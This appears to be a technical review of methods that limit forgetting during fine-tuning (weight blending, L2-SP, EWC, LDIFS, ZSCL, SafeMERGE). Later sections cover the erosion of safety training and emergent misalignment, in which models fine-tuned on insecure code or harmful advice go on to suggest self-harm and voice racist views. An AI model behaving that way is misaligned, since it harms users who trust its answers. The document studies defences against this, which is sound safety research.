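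For a new model, generating the side network takes less than a minute on one A100 processor. The side network adds about 0.13% to the number of weights and has to run for every token the model produces. Most of the computation comes earlier, in fine-tuning nine source models, training a side network for each and then training the hypernetwork, all of which must be repeated for each original model. That could be worthwhile for an organisation that maintains dozens of fine-tuned versions of one model. Someone with a single LoRA model can first try scaling its adapter by α. The main comparison in *HyperRepair* leaves out that baseline, so the method's gain over plain blending is unknown.

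## Fine-tuning on several tasks in sequence

Many models go through several rounds of fine-tuning, each on a new task. Each round can erode what the model learned in pretraining and in earlier rounds.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on eleven image tasks in sequence and measured the loss of accuracy both on tasks already learned and on tasks not yet trained on. Fine-tuning on the first task, classifying aircraft, raised accuracy on it from 24.3% to 62.0%, but after fine-tuning on the other ten tasks, it fell to 31.0%. Zero-shot accuracy on tasks not yet trained on averaged 44.6%, compared with 69.4% for the original CLIP.

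Blending and penalties both keep the model close to a reference model, or anchor. In the first round, the anchor can only be θ0. From the second round on, it could also be the latest model, and this choice determines which of the two losses the method guards against.

### Which model to blend with

Suppose that training in round t changes the weights by a fixed amount, u(t), whatever model it starts from. If the user blends each result with the model from the round before, then

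θ(t) = (1−α) θ(t−1) + α [θ(t−1) + u(t)] = θ(t−1) + α u(t)

After three rounds the weights are θ0 + αu(1) + αu(2) + αu(3), so the model keeps a share α of every update. If the user blends with θ0 each time, the earlier updates shrink again in every round:

θ(3) = θ0 + α³u(1) + α²u(2) + αu(3)

With α = 0.5, only 0.125 of the first update is left after three rounds, and about 0.001 after ten.

In a third arrangement, each new task model starts from θ0 and the user mixes it into the previous blend. People do this when separately trained models arrive one at a time, a setting that *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation* (2026) calls continual model merging. These are the shares of the first, second and third updates that survive:

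| Each round starts from | Blend with | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest blend | Latest blend | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Latest blend | θ0 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 |
| θ0 | Latest blend | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.032, 0.16, 0.8 |

In the last row, a large α is risky because each new model overwrites most of the old blend. Setting α to 1/t in round t avoids this and gives each of the three tasks a one-third share.

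Blending with the latest model also has a drawback, because it doesn't limit the total movement away from θ0. The model may therefore lose a little more of its original knowledge each round. After ten rounds at α = 0.5, the retained shares of the updates add up to five full updates, compared with just under one when the anchor is θ0.

In practice, blending after every round can give a different result from blending once at the end, although the two are algebraically equivalent when the updates are fixed. The second round's update depends on where training begins, and it may partly reverse the first. *Revitalizing the Beginning* (2026) reports that starting the next round from the merged model substantially affects overall performance.

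Still, the evidence mostly supports the main prediction. Zheng and colleagues found that blending with the model from the previous task worked better than blending with the original CLIP, because blending with the original lost newly learned skills. *Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models via Aligned Model Merging* (2025) trains a temporary copy of a running LoRA adapter on each new task, merges it back, and finds that merging alone reduces forgetting of earlier tasks. The survey *Lifelong Representations* (2026) cites mixed results. In one study, repeated merging of CLIP models gained little compared with replay, while in another, exponential moving averages gave the best balance between old and new.

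It is also possible to learn the update on one model and add it to another. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, fine-tune an earlier checkpoint, the donor, and transfer the change to the latest model:

new model = latest model + α × (fine-tuned donor − donor)

They argue that later training stages make a language model treat new data as more of what it was just trained on, so fine-tuning changes the weights behind its existing skills. In their simplified model, two sub-networks share the work, and a fraction ε of the new task's inputs goes to the one that serves the old skill. That sub-network then changes ε/(1−ε) times as much as the other, which is 0.11 times for ε = 0.1 and 0.67 for ε = 0.4. With OLMo-3-7B, a language model with published intermediate checkpoints, the best donors came from before the end of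 pretraining, and each later stage produced a worse one.

### Which model a penalty should hold to

L2-SP with an anchor at θ0 can undo what the model learned on earlier tasks, even in weights the new task doesn't use. Suppose the first task moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.26 and the second task doesn't use it. The penalty pulls the weight back toward 0.20 at every step, and no task gradient opposes it. If each step removes 0.01% of the remaining distance, 10,000 steps undo 63% of the change. With the latest model as the anchor, the weight stays at 0.26. EWC also anchors to the model as it stood after each earlier task.

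For penalties on outputs or features, the better choice of teacher also depends on the inputs. Zheng and colleagues trained CLIP on the eleven tasks while penalising changes in its outputs on ImageNet photographs. With the original CLIP as the teacher, accuracy averaged 56.8% on tasks not yet trained and 83.0% on all eleven at the end. With the model from the previous task as the teacher, the averages were 53.9% and 80.7%.

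The original model therefore worked better as the teacher, while blending weights worked better with the previous model. These findings are compatible because blending with θ0 shrinks every earlier update, including the ones that taught the model about aircraft. Matching the original's answers on general photographs leaves the network fairly free to keep what it has learned about aircraft, because few of those photographs test that knowledge. Using a teacher that has already drifted carries its errors into the next round.

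### ZSCL

The method of Zheng and colleagues, ZSCL, combines this distillation with averaging of the weights during training. Each training step on a new task also does the following:

1. Take a batch of reference images and a set of reference sentences.
2. For each image, convert its similarities to the sentences into probabilities, using both the original CLIP and the current model.
3. Do the same for each sentence over the batch of images.
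4. Add a penalty for differences between the two models' probabilities.

The reference images need no labels or matching captions, and CLIP need not have seen them before. Zheng and colleagues used 100,000 ImageNet images with sentences from a public caption collection. Sentences made of random words worked almost as well. Variety in the images mattered more than their number. Cutting the set to 1,000 images lowered final accuracy from 83.0% to 80.8%, and drawing the images from only ten categories lowered it to 81.0%.

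Using the current task's images instead protected untrained tasks equally well, at 56.7%, but lowered final accuracy to 80.2%. This is a reason for caution about methods such as LDIFS that rely on downstream images, though LDIFS penalises a different quantity. Penalising the absolute distance between features barely helped, with 47.6% on untrained tasks against 44.6% for no penalty, which is surprising given the success of LDIFS. A poor choice of penalty strength might explain this, since the comparison gives only one result for each kind of loss.

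The second part of ZSCL keeps a plain average of weight snapshots taken at regular intervals, starting with the weights from before training. If n snapshots follow the starting one, each has a share of 1/(n+1). If the weights moved in a straight line at a steady speed, the average would lie halfway between the starting and final weights, like a blend at α = 0.5. The full method also includes a weight penalty of the same form as L2-SP.

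| Method | Tasks not yet trained | All eleven tasks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning in sequence | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| Weight blending | 52.3 | 77.7 |
| Distillation | 58.9 | 83.8 |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 62.2 | 84.5 |
| Distillation and weight penalty | 67.6 | 83.2 |
| All three (ZSCL) | 68.1 | 83.6 |

Eleven separately fine-tuned models would average 89.2%, so ZSCL closes about half of the gap left by ordinary fine-tuning. Once distillation is in place, the weight penalty provides most of the protection for untrained tasks, but it lowers accuracy somewhat on the trained ones. Final accuracy on aircraft was 46.0% without the penalty and 40.6% with it.

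ZSCL was also much less sensitive to the order of the tasks. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled them, ordinary fine-tuning's final accuracy fell from 77.3% to 67.4%, while ZSCL's fell from 83.6% to 83.4%.

### LDIFS on three tasks in a row

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 first on SVHN (house numbers), then on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Stanford Cars, and finally on RESISC45 (overhead landscapes). They adapted ΔLP to compare the final model with the best earlier model in the sequence, including the original. If probe accuracy on a task rises from 80% to 85% and then falls to 82%, ΔLP is −3, even though the final model is more accurate on that task than the original.

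Each cell below gives the change on house numbers, then the mean change on six tasks outside the sequence. Ordinary fine-tuning, L2-SP and LDIFS all start from probe heads.

| Method | CIFAR-10 second | CIFAR-100 second | Cars second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −6.46 / −4.24 | −2.73 / −4.02 | −0.76 / −4.51 |
| L2-SP | −4.53 / −0.01 | −6.12 / −0.37 | −0.44 / −1.67 |
| ZSCL | −3.23 / −2.80 | −3.92 / −3.11 | −2.72 / −2.80 |
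| LDIFS | −0.41 / +0.10 | −0.65 / −0.23 | −0.17 / +0.23 |
| Joint training | −0.02 / −4.74 | −0.23 / −4.67 | −0.11 / −4.95 |

LDIFS did well on both counts and learned the last task better than L2-SP, with about 95% accuracy against 93%. ZSCL looks weaker than LDIFS here, but Zheng and colleagues designed it to protect zero-shot accuracy, which linear probes don't measure.

In two of the sequences, L2-SP kept performance on the outside tasks almost intact but lost 4.5 and 6.1 points on house numbers. A penalty anchored at θ0 could explain this loss, because the original features were poorest on house numbers, so pulling the weights back towards θ0 would hurt that task most. This explanation is uncertain because Mukhoti and colleagues define both penalties relative to the pretrained model but don't specify which anchor they used in later rounds, and because the sequence with cars shows no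 such loss.

Joint training is a form of replay that retrains the model each round on the data from all the tasks so far, with no penalty on drift. It preserved performance on house numbers slightly better than LDIFS but lost nearly five points on the tasks outside the sequence. Saving the data from every fine-tuning task therefore helps the model retain those tasks but does not stop it from forgetting what it learned in pretraining, which none of those data represent.

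The exact size of that loss is uncertain. In the CIFAR-100 sequence, joint training ended with an average of 80.6% on the outside tasks, while the original CLIP's probe scores for the same tasks average 88.1%. The difference is 7.5 points, but the loss listed in the table is 4.67.

### Teaching robots new skills

The longest sequences so far involve classifying images. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested weight blending on models that control a robot arm. These models, called policies, take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They typically combine an image encoder, a language model and a part that produces the movements.

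Their method, RETAIN, applies WiSE-FT to policies. They taught a real robot arm to wipe a whiteboard, using 50 human demonstrations, and to put plates in a drying rack, using 100. They also used three simulated tasks, such as putting a pot on a stove. They tested each policy in the setting of the demonstrations and in altered settings with new objects, positions, backgrounds or camera angles. They also tested older skills, which on the real arm meant 44 trials covering 17 other instructions.

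The usual fine-tuning methods scored 70 to 80% on the real arm in the original setting, but only 30 to 50% in altered settings. In altered settings, RETAIN scored over 60% with the plates and close to 80% with the whiteboard, and it did about as well as the original policy on the older skills. Each score for a new task comes from only ten trials per setting, with partial credit for steps such as picking up the eraser, so small differences mean little, but the gap between RETAIN and the other methods is large enough to take seriously.

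The best results came from mixing some pretraining data into the fine-tuning and then blending the weights. Yadav and colleagues chose the blending coefficient α on one altered scene and reported results on others. An α of 0.5 usually worked well on the real arm, while the simulated tasks needed 0.7 to 0.9. In the simulator, blending only the language model's weights worked about as well as blending all the weights.

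Blending helped more in altered settings when the original policy had been trained on more data. Yadav and colleagues compared three original policies for the plates task: one trained on about 20,000 recorded episodes, one on 76,000, and one on those 76,000 plus a larger private collection. Blending made little difference in the demonstrated setting with any of the three. The third policy did nearly as well in altered settings as in the demonstrated one. The trend fits the simulator results, where the original policy had seen only 5,300 episodes and blending helped less.

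To add skills in sequence, RETAIN fine-tunes the latest blend on each new task, then blends the result with that starting point, as in the first row of the table of shares. Yadav and colleagues taught the policy the plates task and then the whiteboard task, with α = 0.5 both times. The final policy beat one trained in the same order without blending, on both tasks and in both kinds of setting. However, the test had only two rounds and covered only the two new skills, so it can't show how much the older skills had declined by the end.

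### Penalising features inside a language model

Over a long sequence of tasks, a weight penalty has to protect the weights that old tasks depend on while leaving others free for new tasks. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Features* that this is hard in a language model because a single weight serves many unrelated concepts. Networks appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap. If EWC protects a weight that a summarising task depends on, it also restricts the weight's other functions, including any that the next task needs to change.

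They propose penalising drift in the features of a sparse autoencoder instead, a small network trained to rewrite another network's internal activations in a more readable form. Its encoder turns each list of activations into a longer list of features, here 16,384, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed direction per active feature. Because only a few features may be active at once, each tends to respond to one concept. The autoencoder stays frozen during fine-tuning, so features are measured the same way throughout.

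Two measurements support the argument. In Gemma-2 9B, a typical neuron's output involved 500 to 1,350 of these features, depending on the layer. Protecting the neurons that mattered for one task also restricted another task's features 91 to 96% as much as the first task's own. When Ning and colleagues protected features directly, that figure fell to 43 to 61%.

Their method first finds which features the new task activates in the original model, along with features similar to them. It then adds two terms to the loss. The protect term penalises the other features if their average change d exceeds a budget, and the guide term penalises the task's own features if they change too little:

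protect: max(0, d − budget)²  guide: max(0, required change − d)²

With a budget of 0.1, a protected feature that changes by 0.08 adds nothing, and one that changes by 0.3 adds 0.04.

The method has two versions, which differ in what they anchor features to. The data-free version compares the model's features on the new task's text with the original model's features on the same text. The replay version saves activations for 200 examples of each task when training on that task ends, and later holds the features of those examples to their saved values.

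Ning and colleagues trained Gemma-2 9B with LoRA on eight tasks in a row, including summarising meetings, completing code and simplifying German. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Score just after each task | Share kept at the end | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.564 | 0.693 | 0.379 |
| EWC | 0.584 | 0.896 | 0.524 |
| Feature penalty, data-free | 0.580 | 0.932 | 0.539 |
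| Feature penalty, replay | 0.570 | 0.970 | 0.559 |
| O-LoRA | 0.648 | 0.965 | 0.627 |

The data-free version leads EWC by about one standard deviation between runs. It was also slightly ahead on Llama-3.1-8B and on a sequence of ten biomedical tasks, so chance is a less likely explanation. O-LoRA, which gives each task its own adapter in directions at right angles to those of earlier adapters, did better than the data-free version every time, but its storage grows with each task. All the scores cover tasks in the sequence, so they don't measure how much of the original model's general ability survived.

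The feature penalty's clearest advantage over EWC is storage. EWC's saved weights and importance values take up 6.5 GB for each task. The data-free version of the penalty stores one number per feature at three layers, which takes up 197 KB and is needed only while training on the task. It also needs the autoencoders, which take up about 0.7 GB but are shared across all tasks. The replay version needs 1.4 GB per task for its saved activations.

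The feature-penalty method includes a guide term that has no equivalent in EWC, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the benefit of protecting features instead of weights. In a single run without that term, the feature penalty's final score was 0.480, below EWC's 0.524. Adding the guide term raised it to 0.538, so much of the method's success seems to come from making the new task's features move.

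## Keeping safety training through later fine-tuning

Before a user fine-tunes a chat model, its developers have usually given it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and to avoid endangering or deceiving people. Later fine-tuning can erode this behaviour like any other earlier skill, so it counts as knowledge to retain, and θ0, the original model, here means the safety-trained model.

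A model can lose safety training with little change in its general benchmark scores. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems. Its score on MMLU, an exam-style test, went from 63.1% to 62.8%, and its instruction-following score went from 78.3% to 78.1%. But the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 11.3% to 28.3%, even though the maths problems contained nothing harmful.

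### Measuring what is left of safety training

Researchers usually test safety by sending a model several hundred harmful requests and having a second model, the judge, label each answer safe or unsafe. The judge can be badly wrong. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer multiple-choice science questions with one letter. The model then often answered harmful requests with a single letter too, and the judge labelled many of those answers unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, but much of that rise was probably due to the model's answers becoming less coherent.

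The same model became safer after fine-tuning on maths, with a rate of 8.5%, so harmless fine-tuning doesn't always weaken safety. The measured effect also depends on which harmful requests are used in the test. A Llama model fine-tuned on maths was safer than the original on one set and less safe on another.

It helps to test the fine-tuned model on several sets of requests and to read some of its answers. The test should include harmless requests too, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful ones. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) separately counts refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming.

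### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on very different subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, report that these models then suggested self-harm and expressed racist and sexist views when answering questions unrelated to code.

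Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, whereas Kaczér and colleagues produced it in a model with seven billion weights. How misalignment is measured may explain part of the difference. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that the rates depend on a small set of questions, the judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned.

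It is also unclear how much of this is forgetting. Harmless fine-tuning can cause a little misalignment, which suggests that some safety training is being lost. But when Kaczér and colleagues trained on good answers from the same subjects, at most 1.3% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with up to 26% after training on bad answers. They also cite studies that traced the misalignment to a few internal features. So the bad answers probably strengthen something in the model as well as weakening its safety training.

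### Four defences

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They then asked 24 open-ended questions on other subjects, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

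They also asked the model questions on the subject of the training data. A high rate of bad answers to these questions is a good sign in this experiment, because it means the defence stopped the behaviour from spreading without stopping the model from learning.

One defence penalises KL divergence from the original model's predictions, and another, modelled on LDIFS, penalises changes in the model's features. Both use only the fine-tuning data. A third, SafeLoRA, restricts the weight update after training. For each layer, it treats the difference in weights between the safety-trained model and its untuned base model as a safety direction, and projects the LoRA update onto that direction if the two differ too much. The fourth adds ordinary requests paired with good answers, in an amount equal to 5% of the training data.

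These are averages over the four datasets, in percent:

| Method | Misaligned, other subjects | Misaligned, trained subject | Incoherent, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Feature penalty, λ = 1 | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| SafeLoRA | 10.8 | 20.5 | 3.3 |
| Safe examples mixed in | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |

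The KL penalty removed most of the misalignment but also about half of the learning. Mixing in safe examples removed nearly as much misalignment and left the learning intact, though the model still gave many incoherent answers.

In a version of Qwen with 32 billion weights, misalignment fell from 30.3% to 2.8% with the KL penalty and to 5.2% with safe examples. When the original model had written the safe examples, misalignment was about the same, but incoherent answers fell from 7.4% to 1.8%. This fits the earlier finding by Marek and colleagues that a model's own text makes good replay data.

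The LDIFS feature penalty had no effect, but it was probably too weak at every setting tested. Kaczér and colleagues raised λ from 0.01 to 1, and neither misalignment nor learning changed much. A strong enough feature penalty must eventually stop a model from learning, and this one never began to. The experiment therefore leaves open whether holding the features in place would prevent emergent misalignment.

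The sweep for the KL penalty is more informative:

| λ | Misaligned, other subjects | Misaligned, trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| 0.3 | under 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | under 0.1 | 2.3 |

No single value of λ gives both full protection and full learning on average. On insecure code, λ = 0.03 came close, cutting misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% with almost no loss of learning. On legal advice, the same value only cut misalignment from 25.3% to 18.4%. Most of these scores come from single runs.

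The protection may also be fragile. Kaczér and colleagues cite a study in which a KL penalty kept misalignment narrow, but the misalignment spread after a little more training without the penalty.

### What the KL penalty costs on harmless tasks

A provider that applied a defence to every customer's fine-tuning would also apply it to harmless jobs. Kaczér and colleagues tested the effect on a harmless task, arithmetic in which the symbols change meaning (for example, "+" means multiply and "×" means add). Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on three versions of the task. With the KL penalty at λ = 0.1, accuracy was 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. Mixing in safe examples barely reduced accuracy.

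The KL penalty did not hurt accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from zero to 44.6%, against 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. The difference is probably that the penalty resists changes to confident predictions most, and the original model is very confident that 4 + 2 is 6 but was likely much less confident about Faroese.

Even so, the complete failure on arithmetic is surprising. Suppose that the task loss and the penalty are both averages per token, with the original model's probabilities first in the KL formula. The total loss is then lowest when the model predicts

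(label + λ × original probabilities) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the correct token should get about 91% of the probability even if the original model gave it almost none. Training may have been too short to reach that level, or the code may have summed the penalty over tokens instead of averaging it, which would make it far stronger for the same λ. Either way, a value of λ from one program may not suit another.

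In a test with reinforcement learning, accuracy fell more gradually as the KL penalty increased. Without a penalty, training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on school maths from 66% to 91%. With penalties of strength 0.1 and 0.3, it reached 88% and 78%. With a penalty of strength 1, it ended at 61%, slightly below its accuracy before training.

A more selective penalty might avoid some of this drawback. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies the internal features that drive emergent misalignment and penalises only those features, and only when they move in the harmful direction. All other features can change freely. Misalignment can still return if training goes on for long. Stopping training early is simpler. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping in time avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance.

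### Blending with the safety-trained model

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, applied weight blending to safety. They fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on four harmless tasks, then blended each fine-tuned model with its original at nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. They chose α by validation score on the downstream task alone.

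These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives the task score, then the percentage of 330 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Task | Original | Fine-tuned | Chosen blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 / 1.2 | 67.8 / 12.4 | 69.2 / 6.4 |
| Medical advice | 52.4 / 1.2 | 57.1 / 38.9 | 57.4 / 4.1 |
| Writing code | 71.6 / 1.2 | 74.2 / 11.7 | 75.3 / 4.3 |
| Using software tools | 89.8 / 1.2 | 89.9 / 3.5 | 92.7 / 2.4 |

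Blending improved both numbers on every task. Across all three models, it lowered the rate of harmful answers in 10 of 12 cases and raised the task score in 9. It never brought Llama's rate of harmful answers back to 1.2%, but choosing α for safety as well could have led to a smaller α.

Farn and colleagues compared blending with weight decay, which pulls a LoRA adapter toward the original model, and found that decay did little to protect safety training. This result is almost no evidence about weight penalties in general, because at their learning rate even the strongest decay they tried would shrink each adapter matrix by at most 2.5% over the 500 training steps.

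Djuhera and colleagues are less impressed by blending whole models. They fine-tuned four chat models on school maths and on medical research questions, and compared several repairs. Their own method, SafeMERGE, differs from an ordinary blend in two ways. It blends only the layers whose updates point away from the safety direction that SafeLoRA uses, and it blends them with a copy of the original model that has had extra safety training. Averages over the eight combinations of model and task are as follows:

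| Method | Task accuracy | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.7 | 12.2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 70.3 | 23.2 |
| Whole-model blend with the original | 67.0 | 14.1 |
| SafeLoRA | 71.0 | 16.4 |
| Safe examples mixed in | 70.3 | 12.0 |
| SafeMERGE | 71.0 | 8.9 |

The whole-model blend removed most of the harm added by fine-tuning, but also a third of the task gain. Most of that loss came from two of the eight cases; in one, maths with Qwen-2.5, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 65.7%. A poor choice of α may explain the loss, since Farn and colleagues chose α separately for each model and task and lost almost no task performance from blending. The blending formula in *SafeMERGE* also adds 0.5 times the original weights to the full fine-tuned weights, so the result is not an average. Dividing it by 1.5 would make it an average with α = 0.67.

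SafeMERGE did best overall. In the layers it blended, the fine-tuned model usually had a share of 0.6 to 0.9. SafeMERGE differs from the other methods in both which layers it blends and which model it blends them with, so the comparison can't show which difference helped more.

### Penalties against blends

None of the studies here directly compares a penalty with a blend. Kaczér and colleagues trained on harmful examples and tested for misconduct on everyday questions, while the two blending studies trained on harmless examples and tested for compliance with harmful requests. The studies also used different judges. Seth and colleagues describe this as a general problem with safety repairs, since researchers typically test each method on their own model with their own judge.

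Both Kaczér and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues tested SafeLoRA and mixing in safe examples, and both found the safe examples more protective. In the first study, the KL penalty protected slightly better than the safe examples. In the second, the whole-model blend protected better than SafeLoRA but less well than the safe examples. This hints that a KL penalty protects better than a blend, but the comparison is weak because the studies tested such different kinds of harm. The KL penalty also halved the learning.

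Blending would be easy to test directly on the models Kaczér and colleagues trained. These are LoRA models, so someone could scale each adapter by several values of α and ask the same questions again. If lowering α reduced misalignment faster than it reduced learning, blending would be a serious alternative to the KL penalty.

### The anchor has to be safe

Blending weights with an anchor model, or penalising drift from it, preserves the anchor's faults, including any unsafe behaviour. Djuhera and colleagues point out that some chat models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, are not reliably safe even before further fine-tuning.

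For Qwen-2, blending weights did little more than restore the original model's safety. The original model answered 18.2% of harmful requests unsafely. Fine-tuning on maths raised the rate to 25.3%, and blending with the original weights lowered it to 17.4%. Mixing in safe examples lowered it to 13.7%, because new examples can teach safe behaviour that the original model never learned.

The anchor must also be a version of the model that has had safety training. Developers often publish a base model, which has had none, alongside the chat model made from it. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), blending chat models with their base models lowered scores on a test of toxic language until they were close to the base models' scores. Someone who fine-tunes a chat model and then blends it with the base model by mistake would weaken the safety training instead of restoring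 it.
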